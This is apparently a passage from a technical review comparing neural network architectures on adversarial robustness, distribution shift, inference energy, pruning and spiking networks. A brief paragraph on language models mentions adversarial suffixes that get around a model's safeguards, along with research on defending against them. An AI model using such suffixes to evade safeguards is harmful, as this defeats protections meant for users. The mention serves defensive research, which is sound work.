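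The amount of fine-tuning mattered more than the choice among the leading architectures. The 66% came from updating all the weights for 50 epochs. The best average was about 41% with only five epochs of training, and about 43% when only the final layer was updated. In both cases, the top three networks had all been pretrained with adversarial training. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best such network ranked ninth.

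### Searching for robust designs without adversarial training

Valentim and colleagues argue that adversarial training hides the architecture's contribution to robustness, so their program, NERO-Net, evolved convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 using only ordinary training. It started with a network from an earlier search, then repeatedly changed layers, connections and training settings and kept the best result. Each of five runs evaluated 400 candidates.

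The program scored each candidate by the weighted harmonic mean of its accuracy on clean images and its accuracy on attacked versions of the images it had classified correctly. Clean accuracy had 16 times the weight. The attack used only one step of 8/255, because a stronger one would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy on attacked images to about zero, leaving the program no basis for choosing between them.

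| Test on CIFAR-10 | Starting network | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary training, one-step attack | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary training, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack | 47.1% | 40.4% |

(The scores under attack count only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.)

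The search found a network that resists the one-step attack better, but this resistance almost vanished under 20-step PGD. After adversarial training, the evolved network was less robust than the starting network, despite having eight times as many parameters. Valentim and colleagues suspect that the larger network needed a different training recipe. The evolved network did better against attacks that were limited by the total length of the change (71.0% versus 60.8%), but that test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

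This is weak evidence that wiring alone can make a network robust. Searching for such wiring is also difficult, because without adversarial training, every design scores close to zero at the usual attack limits. A search could instead use a strong attack with a much smaller limit, but when Bai and colleagues tested two ordinarily trained networks this way, the networks' scores differed by only about four points.

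### Data that differ from the training data

Most failures in ordinary use involve no attacker. A camera may be out of focus, or a network trained on photographs may have to recognise drawings. Researchers call such a change between training and use a distribution shift. Bai and colleagues found that transformers kept an advantage on shifted data even over a carefully tuned convolutional network. ImageNet-A contains difficult natural photographs. Stylized-ImageNet replaces an image's textures but keeps its shapes. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions, and is scored by error, so lower is better.

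| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 8.3% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 10.8% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 13.0% | 48.0 |

Better training closed a third to a little over half of the robustness gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, depending on the test. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs didn't close it either. That ResNet-50 scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%.

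ImageNet-A probably exaggerates the difference, because its creators chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. In a longer comparison with a ResNet-101 of similar ordinary accuracy, DeiT-S led by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A but still had clear leads on the other two tests.

Bai and colleagues credited the transformers' advantage to attention. A year later, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, showed that convolutional networks could match it without attention. They trained every network with the same 300-epoch recipe and gave the convolutional networks three other features of transformers. They cut the image into large patches at the start, used filters of up to 11 × 11 positions and removed most of the activation and normalisation layers. The resulting network scored 18.6% on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 16.2% for DeiT-S, and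 had a slightly lower error on ImageNet-C (42.3 against 42.8). It also scored about four points higher on drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects.

In one type of block in this redesign, keeping only the second of three activation layers left ordinary accuracy at 80.1%, while keeping only the first lowered it to 67.8%. Wang and colleagues chose their changes using the same benchmarks on which they report final scores, so the small lead on ImageNet-C may not hold elsewhere. But their results make it unlikely that attention itself is essential to robustness.

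A design that helps with one kind of robustness may hurt another. Wang and colleagues found that larger patches improved results on shifted data. Under adversarial training, Singh and colleagues got better results when they removed the patch step, and a transformer in Mao and colleagues' benchmark scored 43.0% with patches of 16 × 16 pixels but only 37.4% with 32 × 32. Smaller patches also require more computation.

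### Does ordinary accuracy predict performance on shifted data?

When test images differ only mildly from the original ones, a network's ordinary accuracy is a good guide to its accuracy on them, whatever its architecture. Mao and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers, trained with many different methods, on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as the original ImageNet test set. All of the networks lost between 10.7 and 13.0 percentage points of accuracy, except for one transformer that had been pretrained on images with captions.

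For larger shifts, ordinary accuracy no longer predicts robustness. Two ResNet-50s in the same benchmark that differed only in training method both had an ordinary accuracy of 76.64%, but their errors on ImageNet-C were 57.6 and 77.6. Changing the architecture can also raise one measure while lowering the other. When Wang and colleagues gave a convolutional network 16 × 16 patches, its accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.5% on ordinary ImageNet but rose from 10.6% to 17.0% on Stylized-ImageNet.

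Pretraining data can have a much larger effect than either. The transformer pretrained on captioned images scored 52.6% on ImageNet-A and 79.1% on artistic versions of ImageNet objects. A transformer with the same architecture and nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but without that pretraining, scored 24.6% and 49.6%. These gaps of 28 and 29.5 points are several times larger than those between DeiT-S and the best-trained ResNet-50.

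Models that score well on artificial corruptions may not score well on natural changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites a 2020 study that found only a weak correlation between the two scores, and a 2021 study that found a stronger one when the artificial tests covered a wide range of corruptions.

### Language models

All of these comparisons use image classifiers, and the results may not carry over to language models, where an attacker changes or adds words instead of adjusting colour values. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer failures, cites evidence that large language models are highly sensitive to the wording of a prompt. That alone is not evidence that attention makes models less robust, because a recurrent or hybrid model might be just as sensitive.

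Zhang and colleagues list recent theoretical work on making language models more robust, including a 2025 analysis in which training against short adversarial suffixes (text added to a prompt to get around a model's safeguards) helps defend against longer ones. That analysis is about how to train simplified transformers with linear attention, and it does not compare architectures. To compare them, researchers would need to train transformers, recurrent models and hybrids on the same text, give them the same safety training and attack each with methods adapted to it.

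## How architecture changes energy use

A trained network's architecture affects how much energy it uses each time it runs. The usual unit is the joule, the energy used by drawing one watt for one second. A GPU that draws 700 watts while producing 2,000 tokens per second uses 0.35 joules per token. Most published measurements come from sensors on the GPU, so they leave out cooling and much of the server. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 50–70% of a data centre's power use to AI chips.

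### Arithmetic, data movement and waiting

A GPU uses energy to do arithmetic and to move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units. It also draws static power, which does not depend on how much work it does. If a program keeps only 60% of the arithmetic units busy, or a slower part of the server keeps the GPU waiting, the GPU wastes some of that static power.

A language model handles each request in two phases, as Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues explain in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of 123 studies. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. The GPU reads the weights once for many tokens, and arithmetic is the main demand on it. During decoding, the model produces the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the GPU rereads the weights and the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, and it does little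 arithmetic with each number it reads.

Requests can share part of this work. If a server processes 32 requests in a batch, it reads each weight once and uses it for all 32. But each request has its own text, so it usually needs its own keys and values.

Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, turned this into a formula for the energy per new token during decoding:

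$$e = c + \alpha\,\frac{W}{B} + \beta\,K n + P\,t$$

$W$ is the size of the weights in gigabytes, $B$ is the batch size, $K$ is the size of the keys and values for one token of text, $n$ is the length of the text so far, and $t$ is the time per new token. The researchers fitted the constants $c$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $P$ separately for each model and chip. For Qwen2.5-7B, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters, on an Nvidia GH200, each gigabyte of weights added 0.12 joules, each gigabyte of keys and values added 0.18 joules, and each second added 140 joules.

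This model reads about 14 GB of weights at each step. With 12 requests in a batch, that is 1.2 GB per token, or 0.14 joules. If each request has 6,144 tokens of text, the keys and values add 0.35 GB, or 0.06 joules. The measured total was 0.323 joules, and most of the remainder was energy that depends on how long the step takes. With 10,240 tokens of text, the total rose to 0.609 joules. By the formula, the extra keys and values account for only about 0.04 joules of that increase. The rest came from slower execution, apparently because the serving software switched to a less efficient mode above 8,192 tokens.

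The formula needs both its data terms and its time term to be accurate. On a newer chip, the GB300, the error reached 35% with only the data terms and 29% with only the time term, but never exceeded 2.2% with the full formula. However, someone has to measure the time first, so the formula can't predict a new architecture's energy use from its design alone.

### Why operation counts mislead

Researchers often compare architectures by counting arithmetic operations, which they can do without running the models, but these counts don't reflect how much weight data the GPU reads. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight whether the GPU is serving one request or 32 at once, but serving 32 together cuts the weight data read per token 32-fold.

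In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) tested how well counts of arithmetic operations and numbers moved predict energy use. They measured 13 dense models (ones that use all their weights for every token) with 1 to 9 billion parameters, running on an H100. A formula that assigned a fixed energy to each operation and another to each number moved had an average error of 39%. The best fit was 1.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and 4.3 per number moved. The second value is far too low for real memory traffic, since the GH200 figure of 0.12 joules per gigabyte equals about 240 picojoules per 16-bit number. The likely reason is that the researchers counted a full reading of the weights for every request, although the server could process up to 1,024 requests together.

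Energy per token also grows much more slowly than model size. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3 family raised the energy per token only 7.3-fold on H100s. The paper says that energy grew faster than the parameter count, but its own figures show that it grew more slowly.

The mismatch is just as clear for small image networks. *CARB* (Nguyen and Pan, 2026) measured 13,419 configurations of ResNet-style convolutional networks on an RTX 5090, a desktop GPU, with images of 32 to 128 pixels a side. Energy per operation was 5.9 times as high with batches of one to four images as with batches of 17 to 64.

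They also varied the networks' width 40-fold. The number of operations in a convolutional network grows roughly with the square of its width, so it must have risen about 1,600-fold. Yet median energy rose only 7.3-fold in networks made of basic blocks (two 3 × 3 convolutions) and 4.7-fold in networks made of bottleneck blocks (a 3 × 3 convolution between two 1 × 1 ones). The narrowest networks were presumably too small to keep the GPU busy. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which doesn't change the operation count, reduced median energy only 1.1-fold, though it reduced memory use 1.7-fold.

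Networks with bottleneck blocks used 1.8 times as much energy on average as those with basic blocks. But the bottleneck networks had 50 to 200 layers and the basic ones had 8 to 152, so depth probably explains much of the gap. When Nguyen and Pan grouped the networks by depth, the highest median energy use of any bottleneck group was only 9% above the highest of any basic group.

### What a language model has to reread

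In language models, the size of the key-value cache depends on the architecture. Merrill and colleagues give figures for a layer with 32 attention heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token's keys and values take 2 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, so 32,768 tokens take 512 MiB (1 MiB is about 1.05 million bytes). With grouped-query attention, four query heads share each set of keys and values, so the layer stores 128 MiB. If it also attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens, it stores 16 MiB. A recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores 1.05 MiB however long the text is.

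For each new token, an attention layer rereads all the keys and values it has stored, while a recurrent layer reads and rewrites its state, moving only about 2 MiB.

The cache also limits how many requests fit in memory, and so how many can share each reading of the weights. Suppose a model has 32 such layers and 14 GB of weights, and runs on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. That leaves at most 66 GB for caches. At 32,768 tokens per request, the designs would compare as follows.

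| Design | Cache per request | Requests that fit | Data to read per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention in every layer | 17.2 GB | 3 | 21.8 GB |
| Grouped-query attention in every layer | 4.3 GB | 15 | 5.2 GB |
| Grouped-query attention in every fourth layer, recurrent layers elsewhere | 1.1 GB | 59 | 1.3 GB |

With the energy coefficients fitted for the GH200, reading this data would use about 3.6, 0.9 and 0.2 joules per token, excluding the energy that depends on running time. These are estimates, because the coefficients come from shorter texts and models with other dimensions. Merrill and colleagues did not measure Olmo Hybrid's energy use. Olmo Hybrid also saves less memory over its transformer counterpart than the table suggests, because three-quarters of that transformer's layers already have a 4,096-token window. With grouped-query attention, 8 full layers and 24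 windowed ones would store 1.5 GB, compared with 1.1 GB for the hybrid.

*Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) measured how energy use grows with the length of the text in four models on an A100. With one request at a time, going from 128 to 1,800 tokens of context raised the energy per new token by 17–18% in two models with multi-head attention and by 3–4% in two with grouped-query attention. The paper attributes the difference to the type of attention, though the models also differ in size and family. One of the grouped-query models, Mistral-7B, also has a sliding window, but it covers 4,096 tokens, more than any text in the experiment, so it can't have affected the result.

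Chkir and colleagues also ran the models with larger batches. The table shows how much energy use per token grew in those runs as the context lengthened from 128 to 1,800 tokens.

| Model | Attention | One request | Eight requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Multi-head | 19% | 146% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Multi-head | 10% | 145% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Grouped-query | 3% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Grouped-query, sliding window | 10% | 39% |

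With a single request, the cache's growth adds little to the data the GPU reads per token, because most of that data is weights. OPT-1.3B has about 2.6 GB of weights, and its cache grows from 0.03 to 0.35 GB, so the GPU reads only about 13% more data per token. With eight requests sharing each read of the weights, each token's share is 0.33 GB, and the same cache growth per request nearly doubles the data per token.

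The single-request results are noisy. In these runs, energy use grew by the same percentage for Phi-3 Mini and Mistral-7B, although they use different attention mechanisms, and Gemma-2-2B used 3.67 joules per token at 128 tokens, compared with 2.33 in the earlier runs. The difference at eight requests is harder to attribute to noise, because energy use grew about 2.5-fold for both multi-head models.

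Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues found a formula that includes attention and has an average error of 12%. For a prompt of $p$ tokens and an answer of $a$ tokens, the energy per output token is

$$\theta_1\, d^2 \ell\,\frac{p}{a} \;+\; \theta_2\, d\,\ell\, R\left(p + \frac{a}{2}\right) \;+\; \theta_0 + \theta_3\, d\,\ell$$

where $d$ is the width, $\ell$ is the number of layers and $R$ is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads. The term with $d^2$ is the cost of processing the prompt, spread over the answer. The term with $R$ is the cost of rereading the cache, whose average length during the answer is about $p + a/2$. The rest is a fixed cost per token.

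For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B and a prompt and answer of 512 tokens each, the formula gives about 0.15 joules per token with multi-head attention and 0.06 with grouped-query attention, where seven query heads share each key-value head. In the measurements, Qwen2 1.5B, which also uses grouped-query attention, was more efficient than OPT-1.3B, averaging 49 tokens per joule compared with 21.

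The formula also suggests that a transformer's shape may matter more for energy than for accuracy. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found nearly equal loss in the 6-layer and 48-layer networks, but width times depth is 25,728 for the shallow network and 76,800 for the deep one. If $R$ is the same, the deep network's cache is about three times as large, and the formula predicts that it uses about three times as much energy per token in a long answer. This is an extrapolation, because the formula was fitted to models with 16 to 42 layers.

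### When a mixture of experts saves energy

Chung and colleagues measured the energy use of 46 models on H100 and B200 GPUs. They compared Qwen 3 models answering graduate-level science questions on B200s, running each with the batch size and number of GPUs that minimised its energy use. A dense model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture of experts with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The dense model used 0.312 joules per token with a maximum batch of 128, so the mixture of experts used about 0.09.

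This saving is much smaller than the tenfold reduction in active parameters. Some of the saving may also come from attention, because the mixture of experts has fewer layers and half as many key-value heads, making its cache about 2.7 times smaller. Another mixture of experts, with 22 billion active parameters out of 235 billion, used more energy than the dense 32-billion-parameter model because it needed more GPUs to hold its weights.

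On a small device, the result seemed to be the opposite. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory. They used the board's 15-watt mode, ran one prompt at a time and compressed the weights to about 4 bits each. OLMoE used 0.96 joules per token, 2.1 times the 0.45 joules used by Llama-3.2-1B, a dense model with 1.0 billion parameters.

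Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. The B200 comparison matched total parameters, while the Jetson comparison matched active ones. On the Jetson, a dense model with 7 billion parameters would very probably have used more energy than OLMoE, since one with only 2 billion used 0.93 joules.

The devices also differed in memory. A B200 has 180 GB, enough to hold the 30-billion-parameter model and the caches of many requests. On the Jetson, OLMoE filled all 8 GB, so the operating system had to move some data into compressed storage.

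Batch size also matters. OLMoE sends each token to 8 of the 64 experts in a layer. If these choices were even and independent, one request would need 12.5% of the experts, a batch of 8 would need about 66%, and a batch of 32 would need nearly all of them. Going from one request to eight would therefore cut the expert weights read per token by a factor of only 1.5, whereas a dense model would read eight times fewer weights per token. In batches of hundreds, each expert processes many tokens, so sharing weight reads works well again, and the saving in arithmetic remains. For this reason, Niu, Sencer and colleagues warn that replacing the total weights with the active ones isn't enough to make their formula work for mixtures of experts.

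With a single request, however, OLMoE should read little more data than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Alfarizy and colleagues conclude that resource use on such hardware depends on total parameters, but their data don't fit this well. OLMoE's compressed weights take up 4.21 GB and it produced 22.9 tokens per second, so reading all the weights for each token would mean moving 96 GB per second, more than three times the rate that the dense models' speeds imply. Choosing the experts can't explain the gap either, because it took under 9% of the computing time in the expert layers.

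The reported energy also seems to include more than steady token generation. OLMoE's power peaked at 11 watts, so generating 22.9 tokens per second used at most 0.48 joules per token, half of the reported 0.96. The same calculation for Llama-3.2-1B gives at most 0.39 joules per token, compared with the reported 0.45. Alfarizy and colleagues say they excluded the energy for loading the model, so the remaining energy may come from processing the prompt or from moving data in and out of a full memory. Their study is good evidence against using a mixture of experts that barely fits in memory, but weaker evidence about small devices in general.

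### Batching, software and chips

People who run a model can often save as much energy as those who design it. The table lists savings in energy per token from several studies.

| Change | Energy saved per token | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | up to a factor of 3 to 5 | H100 and B200 | Chung and colleagues |
| Eight requests at once instead of one | 66–87% | A100 | Chkir and colleagues |
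| Optimised serving software instead of a standard library | 25–40% | H100 | *TokenPowerBench* |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, in Llama 3 405B | about 30% | H100 | *TokenPowerBench* |
| A newer chip at the same limit on delay | 35% (median) | B200 instead of H100 | Chung and colleagues |
| A mixture of experts instead of a dense model of similar total size | a factor of 3.56 | B200 | Chung and colleagues |

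Batching saves about as much energy as the largest architectural change here, and it requires no retraining. But each user waits longer for every token.

The other savings depend heavily on the setting. In individual comparisons, the newer chip used from 82% less energy to 53% more. Its advantage was least reliable when limits on delay were tight, and several older chips working together could then be more efficient. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, 8-bit numbers lowered energy use in 11 of 12 comparisons with batches of 65 to 256, by a median of 11%. With batches of 8 to 16, they raised it in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, because converting between number formats takes extra work and small batches leave the faster 8-bit arithmetic units mostly idle. The optimised serving software in *TokenPowerBench* used about three times as much energy during prefill as the alternatives,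 so it may be a poor choice for long prompts with short answers.

These savings can't simply be multiplied together, because the architecture helps determine how large a batch can be. GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture of experts from OpenAI, left so little free memory on an 80 GB H100 that the server could handle only 64 requests at once. Adding a second H100 raised the limit to 2,048 and cut the energy per token by 68%. On a B200, the model already ran with large batches, and adding a second GPU only increased energy use.

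### Energy per correct answer

A low energy per token saves little if a model needs many more tokens to get the right answer. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B as an ordinary chatbot and as a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps. Chat answers averaged 627 tokens at 0.151 joules each, or 95 joules per answer. Reasoning answers averaged 7,035 tokens at 0.312 joules each, or 2,192 joules per answer. The energy per token about doubled because longer texts need larger caches, which reduced the maximum batch from 512 requests to 128.

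The energy per correct answer is the energy per answer divided by the share of answers that are correct. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues combined their formula with published accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, for two models with different limits on answer length.

| Model | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Energy per answer | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
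| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 3% | 89 J | 3,000 J |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4,063 | 14% | 299 J | 2,100 J |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11,896 | 46% | 2,265 J | 4,900 J |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2,048 | 2% | 131 J | 6,600 J |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,515 | 15% | 312 J | 2,100 J |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8,145 | 44% | 1,363 J | 3,100 J |

At about 45% accuracy, the larger model uses 40% less energy per answer than the smaller one. It needs fewer tokens, and four of its query heads share each key-value head, compared with two in the smaller model. Both models use the least energy per correct answer at an intermediate answer length. The researchers calculated these energies with a formula instead of measuring them, and the longest answers are about three times longer than any used to fit it. The test has only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 2% or 3% means about one correct answer.

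The cache matters even more for coding agents, because they often work with very long texts. The median request to GitHub Copilot's coding agent has about 68,000 tokens of context and produces 247 tokens. If the server can reuse stored keys and values for 63,000 of the context tokens, the formula gives 669 joules for such a request to Llama 3.1 8B. Rereading the cache takes 574 of those joules. If only a quarter of the layers used full attention, as in a hybrid, and the energy for rereading fell in proportion, it would drop to about 143 joules. This too is a large extrapolation, since the formula was fitted to prompts of at most 4,096 tokens.

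### Training and inference

During training, a network processes whole texts in parallel, so it doesn't have to reread a cache for each new token. An architecture can therefore save energy in use without saving much in training. Olmo Hybrid may save energy in both. It reached the transformer's loss with 35% fewer training operations, and in early tests it trained at least as fast per token. If the GPUs drew similar power, it probably saved a similar share of the energy, but Merrill and colleagues report only tokens and operations.

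Which saving matters more depends on how much people use the model. Training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 transformer took roughly $6 \times 6.8\ \text{billion} \times 6\ \text{trillion}$, or $2.4 \times 10^{23}$, operations. At 1.9 picojoules per operation, a very rough estimate fitted for the H100, that is about 130 megawatt-hours. At 0.3 joules per token, the model would use the same amount of energy to generate about 1.5 trillion tokens. By comparison, Niu, Sencer and colleagues cite Google's report that its products processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, counting all its models.

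Masthan Ali and colleagues repeat a popular estimate, from a 2019 Amazon report, that inference accounts for nearly 90% of a model's lifetime energy use. The report predates today's chatbots, so it is weak evidence about current models. The share also varies from model to model. For a research model that few people ever use, a 35% saving in training could matter more than a smaller cache.

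## Whether one network can be accurate, robust and cheap to run

According to the law of robustness, a network needs more parameters to be robust, but a chip uses less energy when it reads fewer weights and does less arithmetic. These goals don't always conflict, because a mixture of experts can have many parameters and still save energy. Designers can also remove weights after training, use neurons that are inactive most of the time, or run the network on less precise but more efficient hardware.

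### Pruning and low-rank compression

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they matter least, so it saves energy only on hardware that can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters, which leaves a smaller network that ordinary chips can run faster. Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. For example, replacing a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a 1,000 × 50 matrix and a 50 × 1,000 matrix reduces the number of weights from a million to 100,000.

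Structured pruning and low-rank compression work well only if a few neurons or directions account for most of what a layer does. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that this concentration also helps attackers.

A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure these amounts. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared weights, so matrices with the same sum can spread their stretching over many directions or concentrate it in a few. If 100 singular values all equal 1, no change to the input grows. If four equal 5 and the rest are zero, the sum is the same and the matrix is much easier to compress, but a change in one of those four directions becomes five times as large in the next layer.

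For a matrix $W$ with $h$ singular values, of which $k$ are dominant, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

Here $\|W\|_2$ is the largest stretch and $\|W\|_F$ is the overall size (10 in both examples). $\epsilon$ is the share of the singular values' total that lies outside the dominant ones, and $\beta$ measures how unequal the dominant ones are. The bound is exactly 1 when all 100 values equal 1. In the concentrated case it rises to 25, while the true stretch is 5, so the bound is loose but increases when the true stretch does. Multiplying such bounds over all the layers, with a correction for how well their sensitive directions line up, gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

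An upper bound can't prove that a network is fragile, so the experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers trained small networks on MNIST with a penalty that pushed the weights towards low rank, while keeping the overall size of the first layer fixed. As the penalty grew, the networks tolerated heavier compression but became less accurate under attack, and the attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions. Concentrating the weights in fewer neurons similarly reduced robustness in larger convolutional networks and transformers. Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but the more compressible ones remained easier to attack.

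Concentrating the weights also made the networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on many images. Enlarging all the weights without concentrating them made ordinary attacks more effective but did not create this vulnerability.

Training a network to be compressible does harm even before pruning begins. In adversarially trained networks, the version trained this way never outperformed the unpruned ordinary version. But the ordinary version deteriorated much faster as more filters were removed, so training for compressibility can still be worthwhile for someone who has to prune heavily. Keeping the dominant filters similar in size and letting the number of filters removed vary by layer reduced the losses.

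Unstructured pruning can do much less harm. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) gave each weight of an adversarially trained network an importance score, trained the scores on attacked images and kept the weights that scored highest. On Tiny-ImageNet, removing 90% of a conventional network's weights lowered its clean accuracy from 57.7% to 54.4%, and its robust accuracy at 2/255 from 39.6% to 35.8%. This is compatible with the findings of Barsbey and colleagues, because scattered cuts can thin out a layer without concentrating its effect in a few neurons. However, scattered zeros do little to improve efficiency on many chips.

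### When pulses save energy

A spiking neural network can make use of zeros more easily. Its neurons communicate in pulses, called spikes, over a series of time steps. Each neuron adds the weighted spikes it receives to a running total, its membrane potential. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. A spike has a value of 1, so the receiving neuron adds the weight without multiplying, and a neuron that doesn't spike causes no additions.

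Spiking networks most often represent the strength of a signal by the number of pulses. With three time steps, a neuron can send zero, one, two or three pulses, which is as much information as a two-bit number. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared each spiking network with a conventional one that had the same layers and equally coarse signals.

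The comparison depends mostly on the energy used to move data. Sending pulses one by one across a neuromorphic chip (one designed for spiking networks) takes about 3 picojoules per bit, because each pulse needs routing information. Sending a steady stream of data takes about 0.25 picojoules per bit. Yan and colleagues calculate that a spiking network with five time steps saves energy only if its neurons send pulses in fewer than about 5.7% of the steps on average. Changing any one of the data-movement energy figures by half moves this threshold to between 3.4% and 10.8%.

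They then measured pulse rates in 12 versions of VGG16, an older convolutional design, and put them into the formula. Only one spiking version used less energy than its conventional counterpart, and the saving was 1.3%. That version ran for three time steps and classified 82.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Running it for five time steps raised its accuracy to 91.8%, but it then used 41% more energy than the conventional network.

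With a code in which each active neuron sends only one pulse, the spiking network used less energy than the conventional one in seven of the 12 cases. It used less in all 12 if moving single pulses takes no more energy than moving a steady stream. However, a spiking version of the language model Llama-2 7B with 15 time steps was estimated to use 3.8 times as much energy as the conventional version.

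### Attacks that suit spiking networks

Spiking alone doesn't make a network robust. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an undefended spiking network kept only 5.92% accuracy under a one-step attack. But *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one undefended spiking design resisted attacks about as well as several defended networks, while another did not. It links the difference to sparse gradients, which could mean that the network is hard to fool or that the attack is poor at finding its weaknesses.

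The difficulty is that a pulse is either on or off. A tiny change in a neuron's potential usually leaves its output unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has nothing to follow. Researchers replace it with a smooth stand-in, called a surrogate gradient. A common one is

$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]}$$

where $x$ is the distance between the potential and the threshold. A larger $\alpha$ imitates the sudden jump more accurately, but the signal fades faster away from the threshold. At $x = 1$, $g$ is 0.092 if $\alpha$ is 2 and 0.010 if $\alpha$ is 20.

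Many researchers attack a network with the same surrogate they used to train it. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) found that an attack's success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) therefore attacked each network with several surrogates. One of its networks was 26.5% accurate under an earlier attack designed for spiking networks, but 19.7% accurate under the attack that combined surrogates.

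Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) went further in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjusting $\alpha$ separately for every neuron, time step and image during the attack. Neurons that stay close to their threshold get a sharp surrogate, and the others get a flatter one. They also adapted the size of each attack step, because standard attacks had not fully converged even after hundreds of steps. Their attack succeeded substantially more often against networks that had undergone four kinds of adversarial training, and they concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks.

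This is a reason to retest favourable results. For example, *Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports spiking networks up to twice as robust as conventional ones on CIFAR-10. These networks receive the most important information in the first time steps and can produce an output early, before the effects of an attack build up.

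Schmolli and colleagues compared the two types more closely and found neither more robust in general. They copied the weights of a pruned, adversarially trained VGG-16 into a spiking network, fine-tuned it and attacked both networks, using several surrogates for the spiking one. With changes of up to 2/255, the conventional network was far more accurate (79.5% against 62.6%), but at 8/255 the spiking network was slightly ahead (21.1% against 19.3%). Results were also mixed under Square Attack, which needs no gradients and so works the same way on both networks. At 8/255, the conventional network was ahead after 500 queries (61.1% against 52.3%), but the spiking one was ahead after 5,000 (36.3% against 32.7%).

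### Claims from neuromorphic hardware

*Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (Kaczmarek, 2026) reports gains in both robustness and energy efficiency on a real chip, the BrainChip Akida. Kaczmarek used a spiking network to look for faults in data that imitated a lunar rover's sensor readings, then added three defences one after another and measured the energy use each time.

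| Configuration | Clean score (F1) | Successful PGD attacks | Energy per input (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.86 | 82.1% | 48.2 |
| Input encoded as probabilities of pulse patterns | 0.85 | 45.9% | 51.4 |
| Thresholds that rise after each pulse | 0.86 | 32.1% | 49.8 |
| Less learning in connections whose weights fluctuate | 0.87 | 18.7% | 45.1 |

The encoding increased energy use, but the other two defences reduced the network's activity, which ended 6% below its starting level. The chip uses energy mainly when neurons send pulses, so the lower activity explains the energy saving well.

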